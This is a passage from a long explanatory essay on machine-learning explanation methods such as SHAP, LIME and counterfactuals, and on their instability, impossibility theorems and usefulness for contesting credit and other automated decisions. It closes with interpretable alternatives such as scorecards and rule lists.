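Averaging also settles how to assign the 10 points that income and residence lose jointly, which the American rules on credit refusals left open. With the same comparison group, the applicants who scored 70, SHAP gives −35 for income, −5 for residence and +10 for debt. The scores for income and residence each include half of the joint loss.

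Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The shares add up to the gap (90 − 40 − 10 = 40). A feature missing from the input gets no share. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. Computing Shapley values can take a long time because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP method tries only a sample of combinations and estimates the shares with a weighted linear regression. This form of SHAP closely resembles LIME but uses a different weighting.

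### The reference decides the explanation

SHAP can also compare the same refused applicant with someone who has no steady income, high debt and a short residence, and who scores 20. The two differ only in debt. The applicant scores 20 points higher, and SHAP attributes the whole gap to low debt. Income and residence get 0, and the explanation contains no reason for the refusal.

Both calculations are correct and faithful to the model. They differ because one explains why the score is 40 rather than 90, and the other explains why it is 40 rather than 20. In practice, the reference is usually a sample of past cases, called the *background data*, and the gap is measured from their average score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible person with that average score.

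Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed that several Shapley-based methods differ mainly in the reference they use, and that the uniqueness proof gives no reason to prefer one of them. Their example is a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. Men make up 90% of the applicants and include all the good lifters. For a male applicant who lifts well, Kernel SHAP gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it fills in missing features from people who resemble the applicant on the known ones. Because all the good lifters are men, this method gives sex and lifting 0.05 each. An inspector who saw those two scores would think that the company cared about lifting as much as about sex.

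Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison before calculating anything. But whoever produces the explanation normally makes that choice, which for a loan means the lender or its supplier. The American commentary limits the choice a little by describing acceptable comparison groups. The European duty to describe the principles "actually applied" does not help much, because a bank could report either set of numbers truthfully.

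### When methods disagree

Lenders also have several methods to choose from. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

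Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The six were LIME, Kernel SHAP, and four methods based on the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. One test used a neural network trained on seven features to reproduce the risk scores that the COMPAS program had given 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite order for several defendants. The methods disagreed even more on German credit data with 20 features.

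Sampling error cannot account for all of this, because the team calculated the Shapley values exactly, using all 128 combinations of the seven features. The methods measure different things. In the loan model, for example, the narrow version of LIME ranks debt second, while SHAP with the 90-point reference ranks residence second.

In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreement in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The group is small, but choosing by intuition is worrying when looking for discrimination, because a model that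 relies on something it should not will often have a surprising explanation.

Researchers can't directly check which features a black box relied on, so they test explanation methods on interpretable models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME recovered over 90% of the features used by two kinds of interpretable text classifier. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared feature rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP with the known ranking of an interpretable health model, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kernel SHAP's score rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used, and about four of its top ten features were wrong. However, this test measured importance across the whole model, and LIME was designed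 to explain single cases, though people often use it for whole models too.

### When one method disagrees with itself

Krishna's experiments compared different methods. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the method, the trained model and the person fixed, and ran SHAP again with a new background sample. In one example, a model confidently rejected a loan applicant from the German credit data. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. A lender that took its principal reasons from a single run could send this applicant either list.

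Hwang and colleagues tested several kinds of model on four datasets, with five runs per person and 100 background cases per run, a number common in SHAP tutorials. They counted how often two runs' top three features differed by more than a benchmark derived from randomly perturbed rankings. For one type of neural network, this happened in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three of the datasets and in 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a large set of loan data. Even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons on that dataset. The top feature was far more stable on the German credit data, where the one that usually ranked first did so in about 96% of runs.

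When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can reorder them, so a refusal letter that lists only the top few reasons may list different ones. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found a similar pattern in Taiwanese credit-card data, where the strongest and weakest features kept their ranks across models while those in the middle changed rank. The study used only one type of model.

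Replacing the background sample with a few typical cases made Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs agree much more closely. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the top three features then differed from those found with the full background by more than the benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons, because the summary had in effect changed the reference. Explanations could also be unstable when the model was confident in its prediction. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how explanations vary over repeated runs, although five runs on their largest test would take about five days on one graphics processor. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. A bank would then be less likely to send applicants conflicting explanations, but both methods could still be wrong.

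Data preparation also affects feature scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on American census data to predict high incomes, froze it, and then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. For the same 120 people, SHAP's score for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in all six versions of the banding, while LIME's changed by more than its own variation in only two. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs, but SHAP's score for age also changed more than LIME's in every version, measured as a share of all the scores. Depending on the banding, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's score for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

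Patel cautions that rounding someone's age changes the model's input, so the change in SHAP scores may have been correct. The overall ranking of features also hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. SHAP may therefore be usable for a rough ranking, at least on data like these. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on 32 datasets and concluded that explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the data's complexity and how the features were distributed. A good result on one bank's data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on another's.

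### A theorem about guessing

More computing can reduce the instability, but it does not stop people from reading more into the scores than they contain. An applicant who sees −10 for residence will probably conclude that a longer residence would help, and one who sees 0 for debt will probably conclude that debt does not matter. With the 90-point reference, both conclusions are false. A long residence would leave the applicant's score at 40, while high debt would cut it to 20.

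*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) showed how general the problem is. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

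The theorem treats reading an explanation as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls as income increases from its present value, and sees only the attribution. The test's *specificity* is the probability of keeping the hypothesis "rises" when it is true. Its *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting "rises" when the score in fact falls. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the explanation and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

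specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no reading of the attribution is guaranteed to beat the coin.

A model whose only feature is income shows why. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, whatever the slope at the applicant's income. Two models that give the applicant the same score and have the same average score therefore produce the same attribution, even if a slightly higher income would raise the score in one and lower it in the other. The proof extends this to many features by showing that, whatever a model does near the applicant, changing it further away can give the attribution any chosen value.

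The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the adjusted ones, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Linear models are too simple for the theorem to apply, and attributions describe them correctly. The theorem also does not cover the loan model, with its three yes-or-no features, although that model produces the same kind of error.

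A worst case over all possible models might not reflect the models that companies train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, ten per dataset. They checked whether attributions could predict if raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because those networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

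Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For the loan applicant, one query with a steady income returns 70, which answers the question. If a model's output cannot change faster than some known rate, enough random queries will reveal whether it responds to a feature. In one of their examples, with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never produce a false positive. A developer can run that many queries in an afternoon, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter cannot query the model.

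### When an explanation narrows things down

Bilodeau's theorem concerns particular conclusions drawn from particular methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues apply a much weaker standard to more kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (first posted in 2025, revised November 2026). An explanation meets their standard if the reader learns anything from it about how the model treats other people, beyond what the decision already reveals.

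The test for whether an explanation is *informative* starts with a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the applicant's result rules out every model that would have given a different one, which leaves a set called F(predict). Learning the explanation rules out every model for which that explanation would be wrong, which leaves F(explain). For a random sample of other people, each set of models allows certain combinations of results. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero over the choice of sample, F(explain) allows fewer combinations than F(predict). Otherwise, any results that were possible for those people before the explanation are still possible after it.

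Günther and colleagues also cover *anchors*. An anchor pairs a rule, such as "no steady income and under 30", with the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. For a perfect anchor, that share is 100%. A weak counterfactual explanation is any changed input that reverses the decision, while a strong one is the nearest such input.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
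|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness | Functions whose steepness is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Imperfect anchor | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Perfect anchor | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees with a depth limit; functions of limited steepness, if the reader also gets the new score |
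| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

These explanations all fail because each depends only on the model's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and a sufficiently complex model can do anything elsewhere. A SHAP value, for example, depends only on the overall average and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited size can put everyone else in tiny branches of their own. Explaining more cases does not help, because the same argument applies to any finite number of explanations.

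The result for sums of one-feature trees is especially damaging for SHAP. In such a model each feature contributes separately, and SHAP recovers those contributions exactly. But if the tree can have any number of branches, knowing what one income contributed doesn't help predict what a slightly different income would contribute.

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals avoid this problem because they describe a whole region of cases. If the nearest case with the opposite decision is a certain distance from the applicant, every closer case gets the same decision as the applicant. But practical search programs aren't guaranteed to find the nearest case, so the counterfactuals companies can send are normally weak.

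The loan model can show how two models share an explanation. Let the bank's original formula be model A, and suppose a competitor uses model B:

score = 20 + D·(20 + 30·I + 20·I·A)

The two give identical scores to everyone with low debt. Model B gives 20 to everyone else, however good their record.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 40, refusal | 40, refusal |
| SHAP values against the 90-point reference | Income −40, residence −10, debt 0 | Income −40, residence −10, debt 0 |
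| Steady income, high debt, long residence | 70, approval | 20, refusal |

The refused applicant gets the same decision and the same explanation from both lenders. The explanation doesn't show that one lender refuses everyone with high debt, and the 0 next to debt suggests that neither lender considers it. The explanation does rule out some models here, such as one that gives 40 to everyone with low debt, because a model with only eight possible inputs is simple. With unlimited trees and finely graded features, it wouldn't rule out even those.

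### What developers get out of them

Even so, LIME helped people find faults in models in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments. In one, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

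Another classifier, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right on 94% of held-out posts but only 57% of web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Crowd workers with no training in machine learning used LIME's explanations to pick out words the classifier should ignore. Its accuracy on the web pages improved after they had spent about 11 minutes on each version of the classifier.

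This is good evidence that explanations can help, although in the wolf experiment the researchers had planted the fault and made it easy to recognise. It is also compatible with the theorems. A developer treats an explanation as a lead and can check it by removing the suspicious feature, retraining the model or running new cases. If the lead is false, the developer loses some time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Günther and colleagues accept this use, but object to relying on explanations where people expect a dependable account, as they do in legal settings. An applicant usually has no way to check the explanation they receive.

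Günther and colleagues' positive results suggest that adding a fact about the model to the explanation would partly remedy the problem. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a monthly income of €2,400 would have brought the score to 70, and adds that a €100 change in income can never move the score by more than 5 points. The applicant can work out that €2,200 would also be enough, because the score would still be at least 60. Without the added fact, the applicant could not be sure that even €2,399 would be enough.

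A limit on a tree's depth can play a similar role. How much a reader learns this way is still unclear, because the definition of "informative" requires only that the explanation rule something out. The added fact must also be true, and the applicant cannot verify either that fact or the scores from the letter. If the tree is shallow enough, the bank could simply publish it.

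## Does knowing what would change a decision help a person challenge it?

A refused applicant may care more about what would have led to approval than about how much each feature contributed to the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations tell people what would have changed the decision, without explaining the model's internal workings. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. They hoped that such counterfactual explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

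### Finding the nearest approval

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, a program holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. It looks for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f is the model, y′ is the target score, and d measures the distance between the two files. The number λ sets how much missing the target score counts relative to distance. The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to y′.

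Wachter and colleagues suggested this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it puts income and years of residence on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

In the loan model, the refused applicant has low debt, no steady income and a short residence, and scores 40. Suppose the target score is 70 and each changed fact counts as a distance of 1. A steady income would raise the score to 70, and no other single change would bring approval. At λ = 0.001, leaving the file unchanged has a penalty of 0.001 × 30² = 0.9 and switching income has a penalty of 1, so the program changes nothing. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for leaving the file unchanged rises to 9 while the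 penalty for switching income stays at 1, so the program switches income.

The choice of distance affects whether the proposed changes are plausible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. With a plain squared distance that ignored the features' different scales, the program proposed earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. With the distance above, the proposals were plausible. The program changed race as well as exam score for both Black students in the published sample, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

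Firms like the method because it takes little extra work and doesn't require them to disclose code or other customers' data. The software that trained a neural network can also run the search, and for other kinds of model a program can simply try out altered inputs. The network in the law school test had 941 weights, and nobody had to interpret any of them. Judges like the method because it produces a short statement about one person's case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested that such a statement could suffice for credit profiles. An explanation can be true even if it leaves out the mechanism. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) compares this kind of explanation to a driver truthfully saying that the engine died because they forgot the clutch pedal.

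### Recourse and contestability

*Recourse* means accepting a decision and changing one's own circumstances to get a better one next time, while contestability means being able to dispute the decision itself. Suppose the refused applicant is the freelance translator whom the bank coded as having "no steady income" despite regular clients. On learning that a steady income would have brought approval, the translator could seek recourse by taking a salaried job and applying again, or contest the refusal by sending in two years of invoices and demanding a correction.

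Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and contestability rest on different assumptions. Recourse is about future decisions and presumes cooperation, whereas contestability is about past decisions and sets the parties against each other, since an organisation may prefer that nobody find its mistake. Learning that a decision depended on age or race is useless for recourse because nobody can act on it, but it may be exactly what a person needs to contest the decision.

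Recourse also has difficulties. Most people cannot double a down payment, though some can with a phone call, according to Cardiff University's article. A person who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for having just started the job. The bank may also replace its model before the person meets the stated terms, so Wachter and colleagues suggested that it could promise the loan by contract to anyone who meets them within a set period.

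They argued that a counterfactual helps people contest a decision by directing them to the entry that mattered. European law lets people correct their data, but an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person. The counterfactual works well for the translator because the entry the bank names happens to be the one with the error.

### Who picks the counterfactual

Most refusals have many counterfactuals. The translator would also have been approved with a steady income and a long residence, or with a steady income, a long residence and *high* debt. Both statements are true, but the second would be bizarre advice. Choosing the closest counterfactual resolves this case, but sometimes two are equally close. An applicant with a steady income, high debt and a short residence scores 50, and either low debt or a long residence would raise that to 70, so the bank can choose which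 to report. If newcomers mostly belong to one ethnic group, the bank has a reason to mention only the debt. And if it has wrongly recorded the debt as high, a letter about residence will not help the applicant discover the mistake.

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of an incorrect debt-to-income ratio. Since such errors are more or less random, no rule for choosing counterfactuals can ensure that the applicant receives the one that exposes the error. It would be simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

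Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for an organisation's practice of picking the explanations that suit it. In one example, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the experience. They argue that Kenji may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because similarity between people is too contentious a notion to decide which grounds of complaint are available. But checking every ground can take many tests, because some features matter only in combination. A candidate might have been hired if they were a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender were different. Ten yes-or-no features of this kind have 1,023 combinations to test.

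### An error somewhere nearby

Suppose the bank is honest and the counterfactual is a good one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, asked what the applicant could then prove. They separate three decisions about the same person:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the fact that the organisation cares about. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay would approve exactly those people.
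- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the person's features support. The bank approves if the true probability of repayment, among people with those features, exceeds a threshold τ.
- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and the features as the bank recorded them.

If a bank approves someone who then loses their job and defaults, the approval was normatively incorrect but can still have been epistemically correct. "Normative" here refers only to the bank's own aims, whether or not those aims are good. Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to derive four levels of contestability, ranked from strongest to weakest.

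| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the fact itself, such as whether this person would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's features support | Wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | Some similar case gets a decision that its features do not support | Counterfactuals or anchors, joined to a sound intuition |
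| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | LIME, joined to a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels give the person grounds for a reversal. A counterfactual falls short because it compares two cases without showing which was decided wrongly. A rejected applicant may learn that the model would have approved someone almost identical, and reason that such similar people should get the same decision. If that is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval.

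Freiesleben and colleagues prove this possibility with a single feature, x, that runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The counterfactual in their example is 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5. Approval requires a higher estimate, so 0.26, with an estimate of 0.52, is a clearer example. The applicant has found a real error, which is that the model would approve someone at 0.26. The true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so the bank should refuse both people.

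LIME does no better with the same model. Near x = 0.6, it would show the estimate falling as x rises, although a higher x should help. The estimates there are wrong (0.9 instead of 0.55 at x = 0.55), but every decision between x = 0.5 and x = 0.7 is correct. For anchors, the rule "x is between 0.25 and 0.75" guarantees approval, which conflicts with the sound principle that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan. This conflict reveals a wrong approval at 0.49 but is irrelevant to the correct approval at 0.55.

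All of this assumes that people's intuitions are sound, but they are often mistaken. For example, applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign for a loan.

However, the theorems set a high bar. In German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their decision tree refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. They had deliberately let the tree grow too complex, and it classified about 68% of test cases correctly, in data where approving everybody would be right about 70% of the time. The odd result proves only that there is an error somewhere, but most loan officers would surely want to look at the file again. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, and it meets the *overturn standard*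 if it is enough to reverse the decision. A counterfactual can meet the triggering standard even where the theorems show that it can't meet the overturn standard.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead organisations to reverse a decision by their own principles. One is *predictive multiplicity*, the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices give different models with no evidence to favour any of them. (Developers can also choose among such models for their fairness.)

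Suppose a bank could just as well have used any of 100 models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve. If refusal is epistemically correct, 30 models are wrong; otherwise 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller share. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell the person how the models split, and to draw the set of models without looking at that person's features.

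This is weaker support for a reversal than their table suggests. The smaller share can never exceed one half, so the theorem alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. The result is also the same whichever side the bank's own model is on. If 90 models refuse an applicant and 10 approve, the guaranteed chance of error is 10%. It is still 10% if 90 approve and the bank happens to use one of the 10 that refuse, although that applicant has a much better complaint. Multiplicity seems more suitable as a trigger for review than as grounds for reversal.

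A person has a stronger case when the feature values are wrong. A bank that collects public records may attach a court judgment to an applicant who shares a name with the debtor. If the applicant proves the mix-up and the model approves the corrected file, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see the data held on them and give them *what-if access*, the ability to run a limited number of altered files through the model. In the translator's case, too, the counterfactual located the relevant entry, and the invoices proved it wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern counterfactuals combined with general intuitions, not with proof of a fact about the person.

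The third kind is *overruling evidence*, a fact outside the model's features that would change the decision. If software accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. The accusation may have been reasonable based on the submitted answers alone, but not after a professor has seen the drafts. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital model rates Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which inference to rebut, which helps if he knows enough medicine to rebut it.

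In support, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that the best possible decisions based on more features contain, on average, no more mistakes than the best possible decisions based on fewer. If every mistake counts equally, this holds for a decision threshold of one half but can fail for others. For example, a bank might lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. If everyone in a group has an 81% chance, the bank approves them all and is wrong about 19 in 100. Suppose it then learns a fact that splits the group into halves with chances of 79% and 83%. It now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 48 in 100. Its decisions have still improved by its own standards, because a threshold of 80% implies that a default is four times as bad as a lost customer. The principle that decision makers should use all the evidence therefore survives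 if mistakes are weighted by how bad they are.

The larger, practical obstacle is that no bank has a model for every fact an applicant might raise, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the fact matters.

### Is there already a right to this evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues say that people in the European Union arguably have rights to all three kinds under the GDPR. Article 22 lets a person express a point of view on a solely automated decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues take this to include submitting new facts. They read the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps people understand the decision, including what-if access and the split among equally good models. Under Recital 71, controllers should also correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

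The argument is strongest when the data is wrong, because binding articles already let people see and correct their records. A right to be heard is also binding, but the bank does not have to agree. What-if access and multiplicity depend on a broad reading of "explanation", and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the judges did not require that people get enough information to verify an explanation themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training extra models, opening a model to queries and reading everyone's submissions would be costly and might expose trade secrets. They answer that if an organisation can't support a real challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

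### Letting the applicant ask

A less demanding reform is to change who chooses the counterfactual. Huang and Grote consider three ways decisions fail: discrimination, a pattern that does not fit the individual, and errors in data or calculation. They conclude that the right counterfactual can help with the first two, but that nothing ensures the person will get it. They therefore propose letting people repeatedly test their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system.

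In one case, employers rejected Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after he took personality tests. Behm had job reports showing that his condition did not affect his work. A case worker who learned of the diagnosis and the reports could suggest asking whether a better test result would have led to an interview. Even if the answer were yes, Behm would still have to link the result to his condition and show that the condition was irrelevant to the job in order to win.

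The number of queries has to stay small, because someone who makes enough of them can reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Eight queries would reveal the entire loan model. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, suggests a limit of 50 and would require the organisation to justify itself whenever a change that should not matter reverses the result. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she enters a graduation date twenty years later than the real one, her score rises to 0.71. Companies might program their systems to behave well under such tests, so Stewart also proposes unannounced inspections.

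Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among resolved cases, challengers who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. Four challengers had received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost. Stewart warns that this does not show that access to evidence causes success, since lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove. Stewart, who coded the cases alone, also counted challengers who could make specific, testable claims about a system as having partial access, so the measure partly reflects who had a good case to begin with.

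### When the rule itself is in dispute

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes over whether an organisation's rule is acceptable. Their pessimism about counterfactuals does not apply to these disputes, as a Finnish case shows. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit to buy building materials online in July 2015. He was a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a rural area, with no payment defaults on record. His score came from his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and the company did not look at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

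In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The counterfactual about sex was strong evidence because it concerned how the company had treated this man. He did not need to show which of two similar people the company had misjudged. Men in the company's statistics did default more often than women, so the refusal might even have rested on a sound prediction, but that was not a legal defence.

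Who picks the counterfactual is still a problem. Svea Ekonomi first replied that its decision needed no justification, and Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year before taking the case to the tribunal. A company that volunteered a counterfactual could have chosen one about residence. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

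The method also deals poorly with features that stand in for a protected one. The loan model doesn't include ethnicity, so a query can't test the effect of changing it. A query can show that a longer residence would have helped a newcomer with high debt, but only group-level figures can show whether the residence rule shuts out an ethnic minority. Even using a protected feature directly may be lawful in some circumstances. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, advises banks that they may use such features in credit decisions only where the law provides a justification.

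Some objections are not based on a statute. The translator might accept that freelance work is not a steady income and still think it wrong for a bank to refuse everyone who lacks a steady income. The counterfactual would show that this rule decided the case, but the bank could agree and still keep the rule.

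## Would simpler models remove the need for explanations?

Applicants who receive feature scores or a counterfactual still cannot see the model, so they have to trust whoever produced the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argued that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, instead of relying on post-hoc explanations.

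Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. An imperfect imitation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people affected cannot tell that their explanation is wrong. An imitation can also match the black box's outputs while using different features. If a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race, an imitation that uses race may predict nearly the same results. Defendants would then read that their race counted against them, although race is not an input to the original model.

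This argument applies only to explanations meant to substitute for the whole model. A bank can accurately tell an applicant that a steady income would have brought approval without describing the whole loan model. But the bank chooses which of several true statements to give, and the one it gives doesn't show how the model treats everyone else. Publishing a readable rule would solve both problems.

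### Four kinds of readable model

A *scorecard* adds up whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone leaving jail or prison will be arrested within three years. It has five lines. Three add a point each for different kinds of arrest record, one adds a point for people aged 18 to 24, and one subtracts a point from people aged 40 or over. A table converts the total, from −1 to 4, into a risk, and its figures fit the formula

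risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9%.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin gives this example, which predicts arrests within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
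2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Both examples look like rules of thumb, but algorithms learned them from data. The one that produced the rule list looks for the list f that minimises

(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules in f)

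With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

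A *decision tree* is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The loan model's decisions fit in a tree with three questions. The model rejects applicants without a steady income. It approves applicants with a steady income if their debt is low. If their debt is high, it approves them only if they have lived at the same address for long enough.

An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, is more flexible. It calculates

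score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each fᵢ is a curve that shows how the score changes with one feature. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination. The training program builds the curves through many small corrections, then adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error.

The loan model already has this form, since it starts from 20 and has one term for income, one for debt, and one for income and residence together. But there is another way to write the same model:

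score = 15 + 40·I + 20·D + 10·A + 5·(2I − 1)·(2A − 1)

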